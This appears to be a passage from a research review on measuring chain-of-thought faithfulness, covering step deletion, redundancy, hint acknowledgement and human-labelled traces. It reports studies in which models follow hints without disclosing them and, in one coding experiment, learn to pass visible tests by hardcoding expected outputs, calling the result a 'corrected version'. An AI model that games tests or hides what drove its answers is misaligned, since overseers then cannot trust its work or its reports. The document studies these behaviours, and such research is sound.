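*How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports a similar deletion test with very different results. Deleting a step never changed the answer in any of the 698 cases tested from DeepSeek-R1's traces on the same set of word problems. For a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, deletion changed the answer for 11 of 248 steps, or 4.4%. Basu and Chakraborty found 91% to 93% for two larger models of that kind. Neither the difference in models nor the different ways of dividing the traces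 seems likely to explain a gap of this size.

The gap also undermines their main explanation for high scores, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. DeepSeek-R1 had this training, yet none of its steps were necessary. The two DeepSeek models they list as having had it are distilled, meaning that the models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Grok-4's developer hasn't said how it trained the model's reasoning mode, so they inferred the training from the model's behaviour in their tests. The mode's low necessity therefore can't count as evidence that models without reinforcement learning have decorative reasoning.

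Low necessity is also ambiguous, because a model that notices a gap in the text may repair it. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge this possibility but argue against it on the grounds that shuffling the sentences gives consistent results. But a model that can fill a gap could presumably also put sentences back in order.

The study is a preprint, and developers have since replaced most of the models in it. The low figures for necessity are still more credible than the high ones, because failed replies would tend to raise necessity and because *How Much Thinking is Enough?* also found low values. In that paper, at most 8.9% of steps were necessary for any of four models on two sets of mathematics problems.

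### Text that follows the answer

Researchers can also look for unnecessary text by finding the point at which the answer is fixed and measuring how much of the trace comes after it. The result depends on how they define that point.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* counts every step after the shortest sufficient opening, and these made up 61–93% of steps, depending on the model and benchmark. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, 41–52% of tokens come after a model first reaches its final answer. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) counts the tokens after the first sentence that states the correct answer. For two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, these made up 29–55% of tokens, with the lowest shares on the hardest problems.

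The first definition gives the highest shares partly because a model can often produce an answer before writing it down. The definition also stops at the first success, even if the model would have answered wrongly after one more step.

The redundant share also depends on which model reads the trace. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same opening parts, the share fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B's traces on competition mathematics, it fell from 91% to 31%. Most of the text that Qwen3-30B could do without therefore contained something that GPT-4o-mini needed. If a trace is meant to let someone else follow the argument, much of this text isn't redundant.

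A smaller share of the reasoning is redundant on harder problems. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the redundant share fell from 73% on the easiest level of competition problems to 46% on the hardest. Redundancy also varies widely between individual problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps about the domain of a logarithm when the first was enough, but it needed all 45 of its steps for a problem about number bases.

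All these shares were calculated in hindsight, and partway through a trace it isn't yet clear whether the current answer will last. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* tested a simple rule, stopping as soon as successive trial answers agreed, and Qwen3-30B's average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. The paper's own method stops when a step mostly repeats the previous one and the trial answer is also stable and confident. This method used 26% fewer tokens on average with no loss of accuracy, a much smaller saving than the 41–52% of tokens that look unnecessary in hindsight.

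### Whether checking does any work

Much of the later text consists of checks. Deleting a check that confirms the answer does not change the answer, but the check may still have been worth writing, because checks help in runs where the first answer is wrong.

Suppose a model's first answer is right in 90 of 100 runs, and a later checking step corrects six of the ten wrong answers and leaves the right ones unchanged. A deletion test would give the check a necessity of 0.06, because it changes the answer in six of the 100 runs. Yet the check cuts the errors from ten to four. A reader who looked only at the 90 runs that were right from the start would conclude that it did nothing.

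The definition used by Zhen and colleagues classifies the same kind of check differently depending on what the check finds. In the 90 runs, the check comes after the first correct answer and counts as redundant. In the six, it comes before the first correct answer, so it counts as part of the solution.

Their training experiment gives better evidence, because it tests what happens when a model learns to stop writing the later text. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct solutions that shrank in proportion to the share of text after the first correct answer. That share fell to 9%, and accuracy stayed almost the same on three mathematics benchmarks. When they also penalised repetitive text before the answer, accuracy fell, most of all on contest problems. So the confirmations seem to have been largely unnecessary in this experiment, but text that looked repetitive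 sometimes helped the model reach correct answers.

It is less clear how much checking the model gave up. In other runs with only the first penalty, the traces became shorter and then grew again, because a model can also lower the share of the trace that follows the answer by writing more before it. Some of the checking may have moved earlier in the trace.

Later text can also make the answer worse. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that stopping early slightly raised accuracy on average, and attributed the gain to models that reach a right answer and then change it to a wrong one. Deleting the steps that cause this change has a large effect on the answer, so a step can score high on necessity without being useful.

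*How Much Thinking is Enough?* proposes a theoretical explanation for why traces are so long. In its mathematical model, a step is either an attempt at progress, which may fail, or idle, and verification is idle by definition. The paper claims to prove that if training rewards only correct answers, the best policy is to reason for an infinite time on average. The proof compares a model that sometimes stops too soon with one that continues until it has made enough successful attempts. But a model that can detect when it has made enough could stop then. If it needs one success and half of its attempts succeed, it will take two attempts on average and always be right, which contradicts the theorem.

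The claim could be true only of a model that can't tell whether it has succeeded. Such a model would have good reason to check its work, so the theory can't show that checking serves no purpose.

### Redundancy as inefficiency

Liu and colleagues, who keep inefficiency separate from unfaithfulness, calculate both from the same total. Let Rᵢ be the support of step sᵢ, the minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows given the question q, and let A be the answer. The total is the amount of information that the model takes from its own earlier text:

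D = Σ I(sᵢ; earlier steps | q) + I(A; all steps | q)

As before, I is mutual information. Each term then divides into two parts:

I(sᵢ; earlier steps | q) = I(sᵢ; Rᵢ | q) + I(sᵢ; other earlier steps | q, Rᵢ)

The answer's dependence on the written reasoning can be divided into two parts. One is dependence that the written argument accounts for. The other is dependence on text that the argument doesn't use, which is classed as unfaithful. The steps can also be sorted by whether a path of support leads from them to the answer. Information in steps with no such path is classed as inefficient.

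Suppose D is 10 bits, divided as follows:

| | Steps that lead to the answer, and the answer | Steps off the path |
|---|---|---|
| From the written support | 6 bits | 1 bit |
| From other earlier steps | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Unfaithfulness is the share in the bottom row, 3/10. Inefficiency is the share in the right-hand column, 2/10. A model that follows a detour exactly as written is inefficient but faithful. If a model's argument is direct but has a hidden dependence on an unrelated remark, the model is efficient but unfaithful.

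This could in principle distinguish a real check from a fake one. Suppose a model finds 102 by addition and then writes that 120 − 18 is also 102. If it works out the subtraction, the sentence depends little on the addition and adds little to either fault. If it isn't sure of the subtraction and copies 102 from above, the sentence depends on a step it is supposed to be independent of, which counts in the bottom right cell. Deleting the check would not distinguish the two cases, because the answer would be 102 in both. The two cases can't be distinguished this way if the model is already certain that 120 − 18 is 102, because the addition then adds no information.

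The measure also depends on which step counts as the support for a result. If the subtraction counts as the support for 102 instead of the addition, the addition is off the path, and the inefficiency score may change even though the model and the text are the same.

Length is a poor guide to inefficiency in this sense. A long aside adds little to the score if it draws little on earlier text, and much of the dependence in a short trace can be in a detour. So a trace with half its tokens after the answer is not necessarily half inefficient.

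Liu and colleagues introduced hidden dependence and off-path reasoning in controlled experiments, and the measure for each responded as intended. On mathematics and questions that combine several facts, the model's predictions were consistently more uncertain when its answers had higher unfaithfulness. Neither measure was strongly or consistently associated with whether the answer was correct, so accuracy can't substitute for either. They also found that fine-tuning models with objectives based on the graph of supports improved the targeted property without lowering accuracy. These results support treating the two properties separately.

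### Training for step necessity

Basu and Chakraborty tested their proposed reward for step necessity on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 200 word problems. The average reward was −0.14 with their method, −0.13 with an added safeguard, and −0.34 with training on correctness alone. The methods train on different signals, so a higher average reward doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful model. Basu and Chakraborty also didn't measure step necessity after training.

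As a stand-in for necessity, they report how much the model's distribution over answers changes when a step is missing, with 0 meaning no change. The result is discouraging. During training with the safeguard, the figure stayed at 0.0000035, so deleting a step made almost no difference. The safeguard was supposed to stop the figure from falling below −0.05, but the figure can't be negative, so this limit could never have had any effect.

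If the training did work, it could make models less reliable. When every step in a trace is necessary, a mistake in any of them can ruin the answer. A chain of 20 steps that are each right 99% of the time is right 82% of the time. If the model also checked each step and caught and fixed half the mistakes, this would rise to 90%. But the reward would discourage such checks, just as it would discourage the subtraction that confirms 17 × 6.

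Another experiment by Basu and Chakraborty suggests that high necessity can reflect an unstable answer. They invented film reviews with either one clear cue or several conflicting ones. For Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, deleting a step changed the answer 3% to 18% of the time with one cue, and 28% to 35% of the time with conflicting cues. They interpret the increase as a sign of genuine reasoning, which may be right, but a model undecided between "positive" and "negative" will also change its answer more easily after any disturbance. Across 11 models, those with higher necessity scores tended to agree more often with a wrong answer that the experimenter attached to their reasoning, although the correlation of 0.53 was not statistically significant.

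Training could also make the answer depend on every step of the trace without making the model derive the answer from those steps. A model that recalls 102 could earn the reward by giving a different answer whenever a sentence seems to be missing. The trace would still be wrong about where 102 came from.

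## Whether the measured quantities agree with other evidence of faithfulness

People want a faithful trace to reflect how the model reached its answer, and a necessity score may or may not measure that. To find out, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the score. If faithfulness were defined as necessity, a trace with a low necessity score would be unfaithful by definition, so no experiment could show that the score was wrong.

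In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had no other evidence of faithfulness to compare their measurements with. Researchers have since tried three kinds. They plant a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the trace mentions using it. They ask people to read traces and label the unfaithful ones. They also alter a model's knowledge, so that they know which fact its answer should depend on, and compare explanations that cite this fact with explanations that cite another.

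### Measuring three properties at once

Jia and colleagues checked their measures of sufficiency, completeness and necessity against planted hints. They measure sufficiency by the entropy of a separate model's answer when that model is given only the trace, which avoids relying on the judgement of the model that wrote the trace. However, low entropy means only that the separate model is confident in its answer, which may still be wrong.

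For completeness and necessity, they block the model's attention to either the question or the trace while it writes its answer. They compare the model's normal distribution over answers with the one it produces when a block is in place. Their yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

D(p ‖ r) = Σ p(answer) log₂ [p(answer) / r(answer)]

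KL-DE = D( p(answer | question, trace) ‖ p(answer | trace) )

KL-Nec = D( p(answer | question, trace) ‖ p(answer | question) )

KL-DE measures the direct effect of the question, so it should be low for a complete trace. KL-Nec measures the effect of hiding the trace and should be high when the trace is necessary. For example, if hiding the trace lowers the probability of one of two possible answers from 0.9 to 0.5, KL-Nec is 0.53 bits.

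Blocking attention from the answer to the question doesn't fully isolate the written text. The model could still attend to the question while it processed the trace, so its activations at those positions may hold information that the words omit. The bank's loan model could carry the applicant's postcode forward in these activations, and KL-DE would then be low even though no reader could find the postcode in the trace.

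The third family of measures uses gradients. The gradient at a token measures how quickly the model's loss on its answer changes as the numbers representing that token change. Jia and colleagues add up the sizes of these gradients separately for the question, the trace and the answer. Grad-DE is the question's share of the total, and Grad-Nec is the trace's share. If the three sums are 2, 6 and 2, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. Since the gradients are summed over tokens, a trace can have a large share just because it is long.

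### A ranking of two models

The validation used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with hints added. Jia and colleagues kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and four other language models judged whether the trace contained an acknowledgment of the hint's influence. They found one in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. A good measure should therefore rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

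Entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec all ranked the models in the right order. KL-Nec ranked them in the wrong order, and the difference was statistically significant. Hiding the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less, although its traces were more open about the hint.

Jia and colleagues attribute this to an unspecified bias in KL-Nec. They also describe a related fault in KL-DE, which is erratic when the model gives its answer a probability near 1. Redundancy is another possible explanation. The hint is still in the prompt when the trace is hidden, so a model that took the answer from its trace could take it directly from the hint instead.

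The earlier log-odds example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are only two possible answers to 17 × 6, the log-odds of 102 start at −3, and each active route adds 6. The last row leaves out the gradient on the answer's own tokens.

| | Trace only | Either route suffices | Trace, with direct route as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 102, trace visible | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
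| Probability of 102, trace hidden | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KL-Nec | 3.9 bits | 0.07 bits | 0 |
| Trace's share of the gradient | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A second route to the answer nearly eliminates KL-Nec but leaves the trace with at least half of the gradient. In the last column, small changes to the trace still affect the answer because the backup is inactive while the trace is there. If Qwen3-8B more often had a backup of this kind, it would score low on KL-Nec and high on Grad-Nec, as it did. Jia and colleagues note in an appendix that KL-Nec calculated with an outside model can be low because that model can solve the task from the prompt, but they don't extend this point to the model that wrote the trace. Anyone with the data could test this explanation by checking whether Qwen3-8B still gives the hinted answer when its trace is hidden.

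The reversed ranking may not be an error. A model can write "the hint says B, so I'll choose B" yet choose B just as often when it writes no reasoning. The trace then discloses the hint but isn't necessary for the answer. Jia and colleagues treat disclosure and necessity as separate properties.

Two models are also very few for a validation, since a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. The three successes are not independent either, because Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are shares of one total. The significance tests show that the two models differ on each measure, but the models also differ in size and training, and either could be the reason. Comparing one model's traces that acknowledge the hint with those that don't would remove most of these differences.

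### Training more information through the trace

Jia and colleagues used the same three properties to guide training. They trained models by reinforcement learning and changed only how the rewards updated the model's parameters, using four methods. The update mask hides the prompt from the answer's tokens, while the gradient mask blocks only the training signal between them. CoT Gradient lets only the trace's positions contribute to the update. FACT perturbs the model's representation of the prompt in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model to be robust to this change.

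In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could score 75% by copying it, and most versions ended up scoring close to that. Ordinary training made the model follow wrong hints increasingly often, though it seldom mentioned them in its traces. All four methods made the model mention them more often, and CoT Gradient also made it answer correctly more often when the hint was wrong.

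A trace can mention a hint without carrying its influence to the answer, so Jia and colleagues changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, changes to the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changes to the trace had a similar or larger effect. The results with FACT were less consistent. This comparison is better evidence than the rate of mentions because it tests whether the answer responds to the sentence about the hint.

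In the second experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters repaired faulty programs and earned rewards for passing tests they could see. Every version learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Nearly all of the smaller model's programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the trace after ordinary training or with the gradient mask, but it appeared much more often with the other three methods. In one published example, the model describes the table in its trace as a "corrected version" of the program. A reader can see what the model is about to submit, though the model doesn't admit that it is cheating.

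Only the third experiment tests for a loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, and CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary training on 1,000 held-out problems. When they added wrong hints, both versions followed them about equally often. But the CoT Gradient version's traces reflected the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one, while disclosure declined during ordinary training. The two masks needed too much computation at this scale, so the evidence of no accuracy loss comes from one method and one model.

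The entropy and gradient measures generally improved along with this behaviour. For CoT Gradient, the rise in Grad-Nec is weaker evidence than the behaviour, because the method confines learning to the positions whose influence Grad-Nec measures. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes a way to check for this problem. It ranks several traces for each question by one measure, trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones, and then evaluates the model with all the other measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, warns that gains on one measure may not carry over to others.

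### What it means to admit a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Applying the entropy, KL and gradient measures to a group like this would give a much more informative ranking than comparing two models.

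The acknowledgement rate also depends on the hint and on how acknowledgements are classified. Across models, Young found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases where the hint was a user's opinion, but in 35.5% where it appealed to consistency. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that gave a user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Changing the classifier would probably not reverse the 35-point gap between Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, but it might erase or reverse a gap of 10 points.

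A missing acknowledgement is ambiguous too. Zaman and Srivastava, who regard such traces as incomplete rather than unfaithful, sampled 128 traces for each question. They estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. If c of the n traces that followed the hint mention it, this chance is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance approached 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, more samples made little difference.

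Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many omissions are cases of incompleteness. But we would expect a figure of 0.9 for 16 attempts if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. The model can mention the hint, but someone who reads a single trace will usually not learn about it.

The acknowledgement check also covers only the influence that the experimenter planted. In the triangle problem, the model might write that it used the hint of 32 cm and then present a calculation it never performed. The trace would pass the check, although most of its text would be wrong about how the model reached the answer.

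### Labels from people who read the traces

Human labels can cover the whole trace and don't require a hint in the prompt. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,000 traces from four models on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. This procedure partly explains their high final agreement.

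The experts had no access to the model's internal process, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. The most common were skipped steps and explanations that favoured the chosen option while neglecting the others. In one trace, the model correctly answers that the word "coma" never stood for a longer phrase. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful because it seemed to overturn its earlier reasoning without explanation. An unexplained reversal is a flaw in the argument, but it doesn't show that the model reached its answer some other way. These labels would also probably miss cases where the model writes a coherent argument for an answer it had already reached.

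Shen and colleagues then tested 11 ways of detecting unfaithful traces. Four of them change the trace and flag it if the answer stays the same. The table summarises how well these four agreed with the experts over 16 combinations of model and dataset. The figures are Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Change to the trace | Average | Highest | Combinations below 0 |
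|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 20 | 54 | 1 |
| Paraphrasing | 14 | 36 | 2 |
| Removing steps | 9 | 46 | 8 |
| Early answering | 6 | 39 | 7 |

Adding mistakes worked best, especially on algebra, where later steps depend closely on earlier ones. Removing steps did worse than chance in half the combinations. Shen and colleagues conclude that such tests are unreliable when the reasoning has redundant or loosely connected steps.

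A language model that judged the whole trace did much better, with a kappa between 30 and 67 on logic and algebra. But it read the same text as the experts, and its instructions were based on the same signs of unfaithfulness. Its success shows that a model can apply the experts' criteria, but not whether those criteria identify traces that misdescribe the process of the model that wrote them.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested the step-removal score published with these traces. The score is the average change in the probability of the answer when one step is removed, so unfaithful traces should score low. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful trace is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 633 traces, the step-removal score got 0.349, meaning that unfaithful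 traces tended to score higher than faithful ones. Flagging every wrong answer as unfaithful got 0.696.

Wrong answers do so well because 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful ended in one. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the experts could probably see which answers were wrong, which may have influenced their labels. The share also depends on the version of the data, since the counts in the original paper give 52%. They therefore analysed right and wrong answers separately:

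| Detector | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On wrong answers, step removal was indistinguishable from chance at separating faithful traces from post-hoc ones. On correct answers, it clearly ranked them in the wrong order. Removing a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.23 in traces labelled faithful and 0.41 in traces labelled post-hoc.

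Angdembay and colleagues explain the reversal by redundancy. They argue that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its trace gets a low score. A model can't do this with a rationalisation tied closely to one answer, so that trace gets a high score. The first claim fits the trace that calculates 17 × 6 twice. The second is harder to accept, because an answer that was settled before the trace should survive the loss of a step. The experts may instead have labelled many traces "post-hoc" that came from questions on which the model was unsure, and an unsure model is easily swayed by any change to the text.

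The same reversal appeared in traces that no person had labelled. Angdembay and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly, added a hint giving the right answer, and kept the traces that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with traces from questions the model had answered correctly without a hint. Step removal had an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. They point out that the comparison favours their explanation, since the second group contains only questions the model could already solve. The first group is also less clear-cut, because Llama answered 59% of those questions correctly when asked again without the hint.

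### Models with a known reason

An experimenter who changes what a model believes can know more about its reasons than a reader does. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made pairs of altered models that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one model should say no because it believes she is a researcher, and the other because it believes she is a lawyer. The explanation that fits the first model is unfaithful for the second. A good metric, applied to the first model, should give the "researcher" explanation the higher score. Their measure of a metric's quality is the share of pairs in which it does:

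D = share of pairs with F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation)

In tests on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that combine several facts, all seven metrics often failed to beat a random choice. The metrics included early answering, adding mistakes and replacing the trace with filler.

Redundancy may account for part of this failure. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the model's beliefs by putting the new fact in its context. The model can therefore answer "no" from that fact directly, whichever explanation follows. Deleting either explanation leaves the answer the same, so a metric that records only whether the answer changed gives both the same score, which the formula counts as a failure. This fits their finding that metrics with continuous scores, which can register small changes in confidence, did better than binary ones.

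The ground truth also has limits. Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations themselves to match the altered facts, so the tests apply to text the model might never have produced. They also have to assume that the model used the fact they supplied.

Artificial examples can also differ from the traces that people want to detect. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models to write a convincing derivation of a given answer, and trained simple classifiers to recognise these traces from the models' activations. The classifiers worked to some extent on all seven models, but those from two of the models did not work reliably on the traces labelled by experts. Classifiers trained on traces with unmentioned hints did work on the expert-labelled traces for one of the two models, with an average AUROC of 0.616 on wrong answers.

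*SIFT* (2026) proposes a stricter test for detectors, using pairs of rewritten traces. A detector's classification should stay the same when a rewrite preserves a trace's faithfulness, and change when a rewrite makes a faithful trace unfaithful or the reverse. This test would expose a detector that relies on wording, but someone must first establish whether each rewritten trace is faithful.

It is hardest to tell whether an explanation is faithful when the model has two adequate reasons for its answer. One of Zaman and Srivastava's tasks asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. The model can choose France because Paris is its capital, or because Paris is a city there. In one version of the model, they change its belief about France's capital to another city, so only the second reason still works, and an explanation that cites the capital is unfaithful.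 In the other version both reasons work, so knowing the model's beliefs isn't enough to tell which reason produced the answer.
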